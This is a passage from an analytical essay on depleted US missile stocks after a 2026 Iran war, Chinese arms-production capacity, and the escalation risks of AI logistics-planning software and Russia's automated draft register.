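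The table covers the missiles whose stocks will recover most slowly. Ships and submarines fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at land targets about 1,000 miles away. Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down ballistic missiles. Most of the figures come from *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (Altman, 2026), and the Tomahawk date comes from Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*.

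| Missile | Prewar stock | Fired in 39 days | Recent output a year | Planned output a year | Back to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | About 3,100 | More than 1,000 | Under 200 | More than 1,000 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Patriot | About 2,500 | 1,060 to 1,430 | About 650 | 2,000 by 2030 | After May 2029 |
| THAAD | About 400 | 190 to 290 | 96 | 400 | Late 2029 |

American missile stocks kept shrinking after the ceasefire. By November CSIS estimated that American forces had used two-thirds of their prewar Patriots, half of their THAADs and a third of their Tomahawks, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

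These estimates are rough. CSIS put the prewar THAAD stock at about 360 in one report and about 400 in another. By August its estimate was 452, according to ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026). Depending on which figure is right, the United States could have had from 70 to about 260 THAADs left in April. An American official told ABC News that Patriot and THAAD stocks were "extremely low", while the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, has said that the military has everything it needs.

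American forces still have plenty of shorter-range weapons. A JDAM kit turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, and the kit and bomb together cost less than $100,000. A long-range JASSM missile with the same 1,000-pound payload costs $2.6 million. But an aircraft has to fly close to its target to drop the bomb, which was acceptable over Iran once its air defenses were gone but would be much more dangerous near China. In a Pacific war, the shortage of long-range missiles would therefore mainly cause heavier losses of ships and aircraft.

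CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that American forces used few or none of their long-range anti-ship missiles against Iran. These missiles are the best suited to sinking an invasion fleet, but even before 2026 the stocks were too small for a war with China, and they still are.

The shortage has already affected American decisions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and in July President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran because of a lack of interceptors. In May the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told the Senate that the United States was pausing arms sales to Taiwan to keep munitions for the war. Japan has reportedly heard that its 400 Tomahawks may arrive late.

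### Why replacement takes years

Stocks were low before the war because the Pentagon had planned since the 1990s for short regional conflicts, and because ships and aircraft win funding more easily than missiles. Missiles stored in bunkers lack the deterrent effect of a ship that enemies can see for 30 years. Deliveries in 2026 still reflect budgets from before fiscal 2024.

Cancian and Park estimate that a missile in the fiscal 2027 budget will take about 52 months to arrive. Congress must first appropriate the money. The wait for the first missile has grown from about 24 months to 36 or more because orders have exceeded factory capacity. Building the whole year's lot takes another 12 months.

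For missiles not yet ordered, the wait is roughly the lead time plus the shortfall divided by yearly output. Allies receive about half of all Patriots, so at 650 a year the United States gets around 325 and would need more than three years of production to replace even the low estimate of what it fired in 39 days. At 2,000 a year it would need 13 to 17 months, saving at least two years of production time, but Lockheed Martin does not expect to reach that rate before 2030.

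If robots halved the 12 months of production, and the extra capacity cleared the backlog and brought the lead time back to 24 months, the total would fall from 52 months to about 34. Those assumptions are generous, given what happened to automated shell plants, and the result would still leave a window of nearly three years.

Cheaper weapons offer a quicker way to rebuild stocks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced framework agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* argues that cheap, mass-produced drones and missiles are the most practical way to deter China in the near term. The drone race between Russia and Ukraine supports the claim that cheap weapons can be built quickly. But LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed drone, carries only a 40-pound warhead, and no cheap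 weapon can stop a ballistic missile. In Novelly and Williams's *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (2026), experts said the new deals would not fix the problem immediately.

### What is known about Chinese capacity

China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States installed 34,200, according to *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. In 2025 China installed 354,000, or 59 percent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Li (2026), in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*, puts the American number at nearly 38,500, which means China installed about nine times as many. China had 2,027,000 robots at work by the end of 2024, double the number three years earlier.

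American factories still have more robots per worker than Chinese ones. Computer & Automation, a German trade publication, lists 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in the United States and 166 in China. Combined with China's total stock of robots, the Chinese figure implies about 120 million manufacturing workers. China's advantage is its vastly larger number of factories, with or without robots. In a long war, it could move both people and machines into arms production.

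Few of these robots make weapons today. Electronics plants installed 96,400 of China's new robots in 2025, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. A mobilizing government would turn to these dual-use industries first. But Detroit's experience in 1941 and 1942 suggests that converting them would take a year or more, and a robot programmed to weld car doors needs new tools and new instructions before it can help build a missile.

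The gap is even wider in shipbuilding. A US Navy intelligence slide that circulated in 2023 put the capacity of Chinese yards at 23 million tons, more than 200 times the American figure. Most of that tonnage is merchant shipping, so the comparison overstates the naval gap. A yard that builds tankers can't build a nuclear submarine, but it could repair damaged warships and build the ferries and barges that an invasion of Taiwan would need.

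Satellite images give the best public evidence of China's missile production. CNN reported in November 2025 that more than 60 percent of 136 sites linked to missile production or to China's missile forces had expanded since 2020, adding over 21 million square feet of floor space. Some of that space may hold offices, laboratories or stores. The images show that China is investing heavily and probably wants to make many more missiles, but they don't show how many it makes.

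Reports of "dark factories", plants that need no lights because they run without workers, deserve more caution. The best-known example is Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing, where the company says machines run the lines around the clock. The claim that China makes munitions this way rests mostly on statements by officials and state media. In 2018 Xu Zhigang, a scientist at a state robotics institute, told the *South China Morning Post* that about a quarter of China's ammunition factories had begun replacing workers with machines, and that capacity for bombs and shells would nearly triple within a decade. There is no public audit of those plants like the one that revealed problems at Mesquite, which had also looked impressive when it opened.

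### The argument that China will act early

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, has made the most elaborate case that American shortages invite an attack. Its TIDALWAVE study, published in January 2026, a month before the Iran war, models each side's fuel and munitions day by day for a year, with major combat starting on day 30. The model calculates what the surviving ships and aircraft need each day, what enemy strikes destroy and what supply lines can deliver, and records when supply first falls short. Analysts used AI to sift more than 7,000 sources and ran four scenarios that differ in how aggressively each side fights.

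According to the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Unveils "TIDALWAVE"*, American forces lost the ability to keep fighting in less than half the time it took Chinese forces. Important American munitions began to run short within five to seven days and were gone within 35 to 40 days in most scenarios. China's munitions began to run down after 20 to 30 days, but substitutes extended its supplies by months. Robert Greenway, who directed the work, told The Daily Signal, which Heritage founded, that this weakness "incentivizes the Chinese".

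Greenway and Gustafson (2026), in *Executive Summary*, acknowledge several limits to their analysis. The pace of operations follows a script, so neither side adapts. The scenarios exclude nuclear weapons and most allied forces, and American forces never strike China's oil reserve, which helps Chinese fuel last. The analysts had no classified data, and information on Chinese stocks was scarce.

Heritage also found that in the most intense scenarios China destroyed ships and aircraft so quickly that some American missiles went unused. In such a war, replacing the missiles fired at Iran would help less than protecting the ships and aircraft that launch missiles. Heritage states with "high confidence" that American weakness makes aggression more likely, but every scenario assumes that war breaks out, and the model doesn't simulate China's decision whether to attack. That conclusion is therefore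 the analysts' judgment, not a result of the simulation.

American intelligence agencies believe that Xi Jinping told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and American missile stocks will not recover before 2029. The order does not show that Xi has decided to attack, since preparing for possible wars is part of a military's job. But in *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that Beijing might choose to attack in the 2020s because China's power is near its peak, with an aging population and slowing growth, and states in that position tend to gamble.

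### The argument that China will wait

A temporary military advantage tempts a state to attack only if it expects to be in a worse position later. Xi told officials in January 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side, and the robot, shipyard and missile-plant figures give him some reason to believe it. If China expects to be further ahead in 2035 than in 2027, it can let a temporary American shortage pass without attacking.

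An invasion would also be very risky with or without that shortage. *The First Battle of the Next War* (CSIS, 2023) describes 24 runs of a war game in which China tries to land on Taiwan. In most runs Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, even though the Americans typically fired all their long-range anti-ship missiles in about a week. All sides lost enormous numbers of ships and aircraft. The game covered only the opening weeks, and CSIS chose its assumptions from public information, as Heritage did. The results suggest that China would have to stop the ships and aircraft that attack its landing fleet, however many Tomahawks the United States had.

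Cancian, who worked on both that war game and the missile estimates, accepts that the United States is in a window of vulnerability. But he says in Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026) that the Iran war also showed how skilled American forces are. Chinese officers, who have not fought a major war since 1979, may have found that more sobering than the loss of some interceptors.

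The evidence slightly favors the view that China will wait rather than attack while American stocks are low. Those stocks have been low for most of 2026, with attention and weapons drawn to the Middle East, and China has not attacked, but that is only a few months of evidence. Much also depends on what Beijing believes about the 2030s. If its leaders came to share Brands and Beckley's view that China's power is peaking, they would see the shortage as a last chance to attack.

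### How closing the window can alarm China

The Army's fiscal 2027 request includes 3,203 Patriot interceptors and 857 THAADs, in each case more than the entire prewar stock. Washington can fairly describe these orders as replenishing stocks depleted by war and making up for years of neglect. But Beijing could see them as a build-up for another war, and CSIS says the eventual goal is a stock large enough for a war with China.

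China can also estimate from American announcements roughly when its opportunity will end, because the United States cannot hide a refill that takes four years and needs public money. If the schedule slips, as most have, China will be tempted for longer. If it speeds up, an undecided leader may feel he has less time.

Something like this happened in 1940. That July, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which enlarged the planned American fleet by about 70 percent. The new ships would take years to build, and Japanese naval planners could see that their fleet would never again be so strong relative to the American one as in late 1941. This gave Japan a reason to hurry, as Russia's army program had given Germany one in 1914. The American oil embargo of mid-1941 contributed at least as much to the attack on Pearl Harbor, because it limited how long Japan could wait.

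Rebuilding more slowly is hardly a solution, because it would leave the United States weak for longer. Putting interceptors first might help a little by threatening China less directly, since a Patriot battery on Okinawa can only shoot down what comes toward it, whereas a Tomahawk can strike the Chinese mainland. But Chinese planners would point out that well-defended bases can also launch attacks more safely. Faster production raises the same difficulty in a milder form. A state that could refill its stocks in months would rarely be weak for long, but its rival could never take low stocks as a sign of its own safety.

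Jessica Chen Weiss, a specialist in Chinese politics, argued in *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (2023) that alarm about an imminent Chinese invasion could be self-fulfilling, because the measures it prompts may persuade Beijing that it is losing Taiwan for good.

### What past arms races and windows led to

Michael Wallace's 1979 study, the source of Scharre's definition of an arms race, examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those became wars. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, only three became wars.

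Critics soon objected that Wallace had treated each pair of states as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of the wars he counted. When Paul Diehl combined such pairs and changed the measure in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and most of the wars in his sample did not follow one. Susan Sample reworked the data in the 1990s and found that build-ups did make escalation more likely, but the effect seems to have faded among major powers after 1945, when they acquired nuclear weapons.

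Disputes are also a biased sample, because an arms race that deters a dispute never enters the data. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this in 2005 by studying pairs of long-term rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and wars than other rivals, which is evidence against the idea that arming usually deters. However, rivals may arm because they already expect to fight. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found in 2011 that arms races were linked to war mainly when they came late in a long rivalry.

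For the United States and China, these findings are mildly worrying. The two countries are rivals and are arming, but both have nuclear weapons, and there have been very few arms races between nuclear powers since 1945. These studies all infer arms races largely from military spending and do not measure how quickly a state could raise its output, so they cannot show whether automated factories would change the odds.

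The evidence on windows is more reassuring. Richard Ned Lebow concluded in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) that states usually do not attack during them. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons and knew that this would not last. Dan Reiter (1995) studied the related case of states that attack because they expect to be attacked at any moment, and found only three examples among the 67 wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Windows that leaders ignored leave little trace in the archives, so if anything these studies understate how often states let them pass.

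In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), a study of China's territorial disputes, Taylor Fravel found that China tended to use force when its own hold on a claim was weakening, rather than when an opponent was briefly exposed. If that pattern holds, depleted American weapons stocks matter less to Beijing than signs that Taiwan is moving permanently out of reach. A pause in arms sales to Taiwan would then make an attack less urgent for Beijing, although it would also make one easier.

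## AI that plans military supply and deployment

Replacement missiles are useful in a Pacific war only once they reach the region, along with the units that fire them and the fuel those units burn. The US military calls its master list for such a move time-phased force and deployment data. Each line gives a unit or load of cargo, its starting point, the ports or airfields it will use, and its earliest and latest arrival dates.

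Planners work backward from the day on which a commander needs the force. Suppose a tank battalion must reach its assembly area on day 30. If loading takes three days, the voyage twelve, unloading two and the rail journey inland three, loading has to start on day 10. Planners then look for ships and aircraft to carry everything. The Air Force's C-17 transport plane carries one Abrams tank at a time, so the 87 tanks of an armored brigade would tie up more than a third of the C-17 fleet for a single trip. Tanks usually go by sea, and their crews fly out to meet them. The transport planes need tanker aircraft to refuel them, the tankers need airfields, and ships have to stock those airfields with fuel in advance. The people who unload the ships must also arrive before them.

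A change to one line of a deployment plan can force changes to hundreds of others, as happened with the German General Staff's railway timetables in August 1914. Computers have helped planners with this problem for decades. In the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, American planners used an AI scheduling tool called DART. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, it handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and loads at a time and produced in hours a plan that would otherwise have taken weeks. Today's language models can also read the emails, cables and slides that hold much of the information planners need.

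### What Maven does for logistics

Palantir's targeting software, Maven Smart System, now does some logistics work too. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map-based screen that combines data from many sources, 179 at US Central Command in 2024, and includes language models that answer questions about the data. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. NATO declared its own version fully operational in August, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

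Automated targeting creates a need for faster supply, because guns that get targets faster run out of shells sooner. Using Maven, about 20 people in an Army corps matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) divides keeping an artillery unit supplied into four steps.

| Step | How staff do it now | Maven's part in July 2026 |
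|---|---|---|
| Forecast the ammunition needed | Estimate from planned targets and the pace of fighting | Already holds the targets |
| Find out what each unit has left | Collect status reports, which are often incomplete or wrong | None yet; the Army is building digital reports that could feed it |
| Write the order | Check the figures and call around the supply chain by hand | Proposed: a draft order that updates itself |
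| Plan the delivery | Coordinate depots, truck units and commanders along the route | Proposed: a live route map and automatic scheduling |

Parcel companies solve the scheduling problem every day, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not expect the software to be the main difficulty. UPS knows where its trucks and parcels are, but the Army keeps much of its information on ammunition, drivers and trucks in spreadsheets and slides that belong to individual units, which are often reluctant to share them.

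US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the whole military, went further during the Iran war by putting data scientists on its operations floor beside the officers. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to the command's chief AI officer, Ryan Samuelson. Samuelson wanted a usable first version of each within 24 hours. One app searched incoming State Department cables for news about bases and overflight rights. Another let the commander, General Randall Reed, ask each morning what had moved in the past day and how much of it was late. That app answered in about 15 seconds, while the same task used to take four or five people hours.

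These figures come from the official in charge, who gave no error rates. The apps he described summarize movements that people have ordered. Work in the Pacific goes a little further into planning. Indo-Pacific Command is trying to build AI agents that together work out whether a ship has the fuel to reach its firing position, where it will refuel and reload, and what condition its launcher is in (Defense One, *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust*, 2026). The Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theater of war (Hlad, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*, 2026). Nobody has said publicly that any of these systems can order a shipment by itself.

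### Thunderforge and the tests so far

Thunderforge is the Pentagon's best-known attempt to have AI draft military plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to be the first users (DefenseScoop, 2025). The system is meant to use language-model agents to propose courses of action and simulations to test them. In May, Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use it in its Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff fight a simulated enemy (Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

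The only public performance figure is that planning teams using AI completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" that it does not name. The figure appears mainly in publicity for a Scale AI eBook. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* overstates it as a 36 percent cut in "strategic and operational planning time", although mission analysis is only an early stage of planning. The control groups make this better evidence than a vendor's demonstration, but the test is unpublished, so readers cannot tell how hard the problems were or whether they involved moving forces or supplies.

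In a 2025 Air Force experiment in Nevada, one AI tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and judges rated 97 percent of them viable given limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and judges rated 48 percent of theirs viable. Richards and Arrington (2026) report in *The Machine Staff* that the company behind the tool had cleaned up the data before the software processed it, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution". The organizers had also deliberately put the human operators under time pressure. An official who worked on the experiment told Breaking Defense (2026) that none of its six AI tools was ready for operational use.

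Both tests suggest that AI can save planners a lot of time once someone has prepared the data. The time saved matters less to a deployment as a whole, because a cargo ship at 24 knots needs about ten days to cover the roughly 6,000 nautical miles from California to the waters near Taiwan. Better planning mostly helps by getting the right ship loaded first and finding a new route when the old one closes.

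### Jon Lindsay on what automation depends on

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that AI will do as well in war as in commerce. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI has made prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and of judgment about goals. Companies have both because they operate inside stable institutions, with shared standards, enforceable contracts and millions of similar past transactions. War undermines these conditions because each war differs from the last, the enemy supplies false information, and people on the same side disagree about the goal.

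He draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising on Reagan's missile defense program in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could test the program's software under realistic conditions before it had to work. He noted that the military's software in Vietnam became reliable only because programmers went into the field and fixed it.

Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new, and his description of AI as narrow prediction is now badly out of date because models carry out long chains of reasoning across many subjects. His point about data has held up better, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reached much the same conclusion from the Army's ammunition reports in 2026. During the Iran war, Iranian strikes effectively closed a logistics hub that the US Navy had relied on for 25 years, and the Navy replaced it with commercial tankers cycling in and out of the area (Military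 Embedded Systems). A system trained on data from those 25 years would have had little information about the new arrangement. But Transportation Command's engineers kept producing useful tools throughout the upheaval. They now do in a day the field repair that Parnas thought essential.

Lindsay acknowledges that military information systems work well on stable problems, and routine supply is one of the more stable problems an army has. Planning software poses a problem for crisis stability because it will learn mostly from peacetime and routine operations. Its users may come to trust it in those conditions, but it may be least reliable in the first days of a confrontation, when they have the least time to check it.

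### Fuel, trains and blood as warning signs

Planning software also affects people who never use it, because foreign intelligence services watch the troops and supplies it directs. Troops and tanks gather for exercises and bluffs as well as invasions. Fuel depots, ammunition trains and field hospitals are better evidence that a government expects to fight, since it has less reason to pay for them otherwise. Blood is especially strong evidence because refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks.

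Military supplies show that an army is getting ready, but not what its leaders will decide. On 28 January 2022 Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, where it had massed more than 100,000 troops. Ben Hodges, a retired commander of US Army forces in Europe, told the agency that the blood did not guarantee an attack but that nobody would attack without it. Ukraine's deputy defense minister, Hanna Maliar, denied the report and called such news psychological warfare. Russia invaded 27 days later. Not everyone had expected it. France's chief of defense, Thierry Burkhard, said afterward that French intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much.

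Soviet intelligence had also watched blood supplies for signs of war, with much worse results. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike and launched Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence asked their officers abroad to report signs of preparation. In February 1983 the London station was told to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, published the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions*. He recalled that many of his colleagues did not believe in the danger but reported alarming details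 because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation.

The KGB automated part of the assessment with a computer model that weighed some 40,000 military, economic and political factors, according to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet analysts thought the country was safe at 60 percent and in serious danger at 40 percent, and by 1984 the model put it at about 45 percent. The precise figures made it harder to notice how poor some of the inputs were, as we would expect from Lindsay's argument.

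In the autumn of 1983, NATO's exercises included an airlift of about 19,000 American soldiers to Europe and ended with Able Archer, a rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, though there is less evidence for the fear behind the alert than for the alert itself. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. Simon Miles disagrees, and argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders never came close to ordering a strike.

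In 2022 the Americans saw blood arriving beside an army already in place, and they had other intelligence about Russia's plans. The KGB counted things in London without knowing what was normal there. An example with invented numbers shows how much the normal level matters. Suppose analysts put the chance that a neighbor will attack at 20 percent, and that blood goes forward before 90 percent of attacks but in only 10 percent of exercises and bluffs. The chance of attack rises to 69 percent if they see blood and falls to under 3 percent if they see none. Automation could change the real numbers in two opposite ways.

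### Precautions that look like an attack

In a hypothetical case, American planning software must keep every force in the western Pacific from running short. During a tense month over Taiwan, it forecasts higher demand and recommends sending jet fuel to Okinawa, interceptors to Guam and blood to a military hospital in Japan. Each recommendation goes to a different officer, who approves it because the shipment is small and running out would be far worse. Chinese analysts see all the shipments together through satellites and ship tracking. They find no announced decision that explains the pattern and conclude that Washington is hiding one. Beijing moves its own fuel forward and disperses some missiles. The software treats those movements as evidence that war is more likely and raises its demand forecast again.

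This case is hypothetical, but each step in it is ordinary. No American leader has decided anything, so an official whom Beijing calls for an explanation may not have one. In the calculation above, software that treats sending blood forward as an inexpensive precaution might do so in 60 percent of exercises instead of 10 percent. Seeing blood sent forward should then raise the estimate only from 20 percent to 27 percent, but a rival who hasn't noticed the change will still raise it to 69 percent.

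Human approval helps if someone senior approves the running total for a region and considers how it will look to the other side, because an officer who signs for one shipment of fuel cannot see the pattern. That senior person also needs time and staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders with fast systems may be tempted to cut the people and hours that judgment requires. Richards and Arrington would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates and answers for it, which seems the right division here. Some staff would still need to know the underlying figures, since a general with only a 15-second summary could not properly assess the plan.

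Advance notice of exercises addresses the same failure by informing other states. The Vienna Document, a set of commitments among European states, the United States and Canada, requires 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. Planning software already holds the schedule, so it could draft these notices with little effort. But the thresholds count troops and heavy weapons, so an increase in supplies of fuel, interceptors and blood would not trigger the requirement. Snap exercises, which commanders call without warning their own troops, are exempt from the 42-day rule. China is not a party to the document and has begun several large drills around Taiwan with little or no notice.

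### Preparation without warning

A rival may also see too little of the other side's supply movements. General Reed wants AI to randomize supply routes, because an enemy with satellites and long-range missiles can study a predictable route and attack it. He told DefenseScoop (*AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026) that the military should move from vulnerable routing to "sustainable, randomized push logistics". This is a sensible way to protect crews from ambush, but it also makes it harder for a rival to tell what a convoy is for.

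The harm builds up gradually. Loads go in small lots by many routes, perhaps on commercial carriers, and a smaller planning staff means fewer people can leak the plan. The rival's analysts find fewer signs before each movement. Once they notice that they have missed a few movements, they stop treating a lack of signs as reassuring. Suppose blood and fuel shipments now give warning before only 30 percent of attacks. Seeing nothing then lowers the estimated chance of attack from 20 percent to about 16, where it used to drop below 3. A cautious government in that position keeps more forces on alert every day and gives itself less time to decide, even when nobody is preparing an attack.

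The amount of troops and equipment an attack requires limits how well automation could hide preparations for it. Russia could not hide its army around Ukraine, and an invasion of Taiwan would need ships that are easy to photograph. AI also helps observers, since software that finds tanks in satellite images can find fuel trucks too. Hidden preparation is therefore most plausible for a missile strike, which needs few troops and little fuel. For a land invasion, automation might shorten months of warning by a few days.

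Rules requiring notice of military exercises do little to constrain a government that wants surprise. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia to explain its forces near the border, and Russia did not answer. Its silence was still informative and helped Ukraine's supporters argue that the exercises were a cover.

### Two systems that react to each other

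If both sides automate, their systems may enter a spiral in which each responds to movements the other caused. No such spiral between two military logistics systems is publicly known, but governments would probably keep a near miss secret. In the systems described here, people decide whether a recommendation leads to a shipment.

In a well-documented case from commerce, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed in 2011 that two online sellers were asking absurd prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, and one copy was listed at more than $23 million before a person stepped in.

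The same arithmetic applies to fuel stocks. Suppose one side sets its forward stock at 1.2 times its rival's, and the rival sets its own at 0.9 times the first side's. Each full round multiplies both stocks by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so they double in nine rounds. Leaders have nine months to notice if staffs take a month over each round, but only nine days if software takes a day. Faster rounds make the spiral harder to stop, but it starts only if the product is above 1. If the rival settles for 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the stocks shrink however fast the rounds go. Limits on storage and shipping would halt the growth, though perhaps not before one side looked ready to attack.

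Some of the pieces for such a loop already exist. Richards and Arrington describe the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, which continuously scans intelligence and offers commanders options within seconds. Scale AI wants Thunderforge to produce "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. China is experimenting with its own decision-support systems. The remaining step would be to give such systems standing permission to move supplies without asking, which a commander might reasonably do if an enemy were jamming communications. A third party could exploit the loop by faking movements, and Reed has warned that enemies may manipulate algorithms into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

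Stock exchanges faced a similar problem in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading in a stock after a sudden move. A military version would cap how much the software can send forward in a week without a named officer's consent. It would also stop the software from treating a rival's response to those shipments as new evidence of hostility. Governments could adopt such rules unilaterally and test them first against a simulated rival.

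A hotline is useful during the pause if the person who answers can find out why the fuel moved. Moscow and Washington have had one since 1963, set up after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages traveled. China and the United States have several lines, but Beijing has not always used them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defense secretary to his Chinese counterpart.

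## Conscripts and arms workers who can refuse

Planning software can arrange a battalion's transport by ship, but people still have to recruit or conscript its soldiers. Russia is automating part of that work with a register that sends men summonses online and penalizes those who don't report.

The labor constraint limits war through scarcity, when there are too few people for the fighting and the work, as in the West Coast shipyards of 1943. It also limits war through refusal, when people won't go or will go only on terms the government dislikes. Machines can relieve scarcity by doing some of the work. Refusal depends on the consequences a person faces for saying no, and a government can make those harsher even if the population doesn't grow.

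### How Russia's draft register works

In September 2022 Vladimir Putin ordered a mobilization that took about 300,000 reservists. A man who didn't want to fight could leave the country, as hundreds of thousands did, or stay and ignore the summons. If he stayed, he risked at most a fine of 3,000 rubles, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026). Officials normally had to deliver a paper summons by hand and get a signature, so men could often escape the draft by avoiding them.

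Russia's parliament changed the law in April 2023, and the new military register, which combines records once kept in separate offices, went into use in three regions in November 2024. According to *Electronic military register* (2026), from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), it holds a man's registered and actual addresses, marital status, education, job, health, taxes, pension, property, vehicles, police record and court history. Under Russia's law on military duty, officials can use these files to register a man without seeing him, and he learns of it through Gosuslugi, the government's online services portal.

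A summons then sets off a fixed sequence:

1. The enlistment office posts the summons online, and the law treats it as served whether or not the man logs in. Meduza says this happens the moment it reaches his account, while EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses* gives seven days after it enters the register.
2. The register generates a decision barring him from leaving Russia and sends it to the security service and the interior ministry. A military commissar's electronic signature is the only trace of a human decision.
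3. Within a day of service, the register warns him of what will follow if he stays away.
4. Twenty days after a missed appointment, it generates six more penalties. He may not register as a sole trader or as self-employed, register property rights, drive, register a vehicle or take out a loan. Regional governments may also withhold benefits.
5. Within a day of his appearing, or proving a good reason such as illness or a relative's funeral, the register lifts the penalties.

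This is programmed automation. Nothing in the sequence needs AI, because the rules leave nothing to judge.

The travel ban is the most important step because it applies before a man has done anything wrong. Even a notice asking him to update his details triggers it, according to Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026), and since January 2026 enlistment offices have worked all year instead of in two seasons. Meduza estimates that a local office can in effect stop any man liable for service from leaving the country for up to a month.

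A government planning a large call-up could therefore send out routine data checks first and announce the mobilization once the men could no longer leave. There is no public evidence of such a plan, and on September 1, 2026 Putin called talk of a new mobilization "complete nonsense". But this tactic would make a mobilization harder to detect early in a crisis. In 1914, red posters revealed Russia's general mobilization within a day. War summonses sent to a million phones would be no easier to hide, but a wave of data checks would look like paperwork. The register speeds up only the first stage of raising forces. The men would still need training and weapons, and a lack of both held the United States back in 1917.

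### How many Russians still get away

Enforcement was patchy at first. The authorities began applying travel bans widely in September 2025, but reports of men who left despite a ban often outnumbered reports of men stopped at the border. A reader quoted in Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) said the other penalties hardly existed at the end of that year. Grigory Sverdlin, who runs Get Lost, a group that helps Russians avoid the war, said hackers had paralyzed the draft database for months.

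The system has since improved. *Russia automatically bans men from leaving country after missing military enlistment summons*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes the first known case of the later penalties. A conscript in Kaliningrad ignored a November 2025 summons to update his data, and about 20 days after the appointment the register imposed five restrictions on him. In March 2026 the lawyer Artyom Klyga saw airport refusals go from isolated to weekly, and other lawyers heard from men who could not get a driver's license or complete a property sale. By September rights groups had logged more than 70 reports of trouble at the border in two weeks, and nearly one in three attempts to leave had failed, according to 24 Kanal's *Пастка на кордоні* (2026). In October The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reported that the national notaries' chamber had written to its regional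 branches about the restrictions on men aged 18 to 30.

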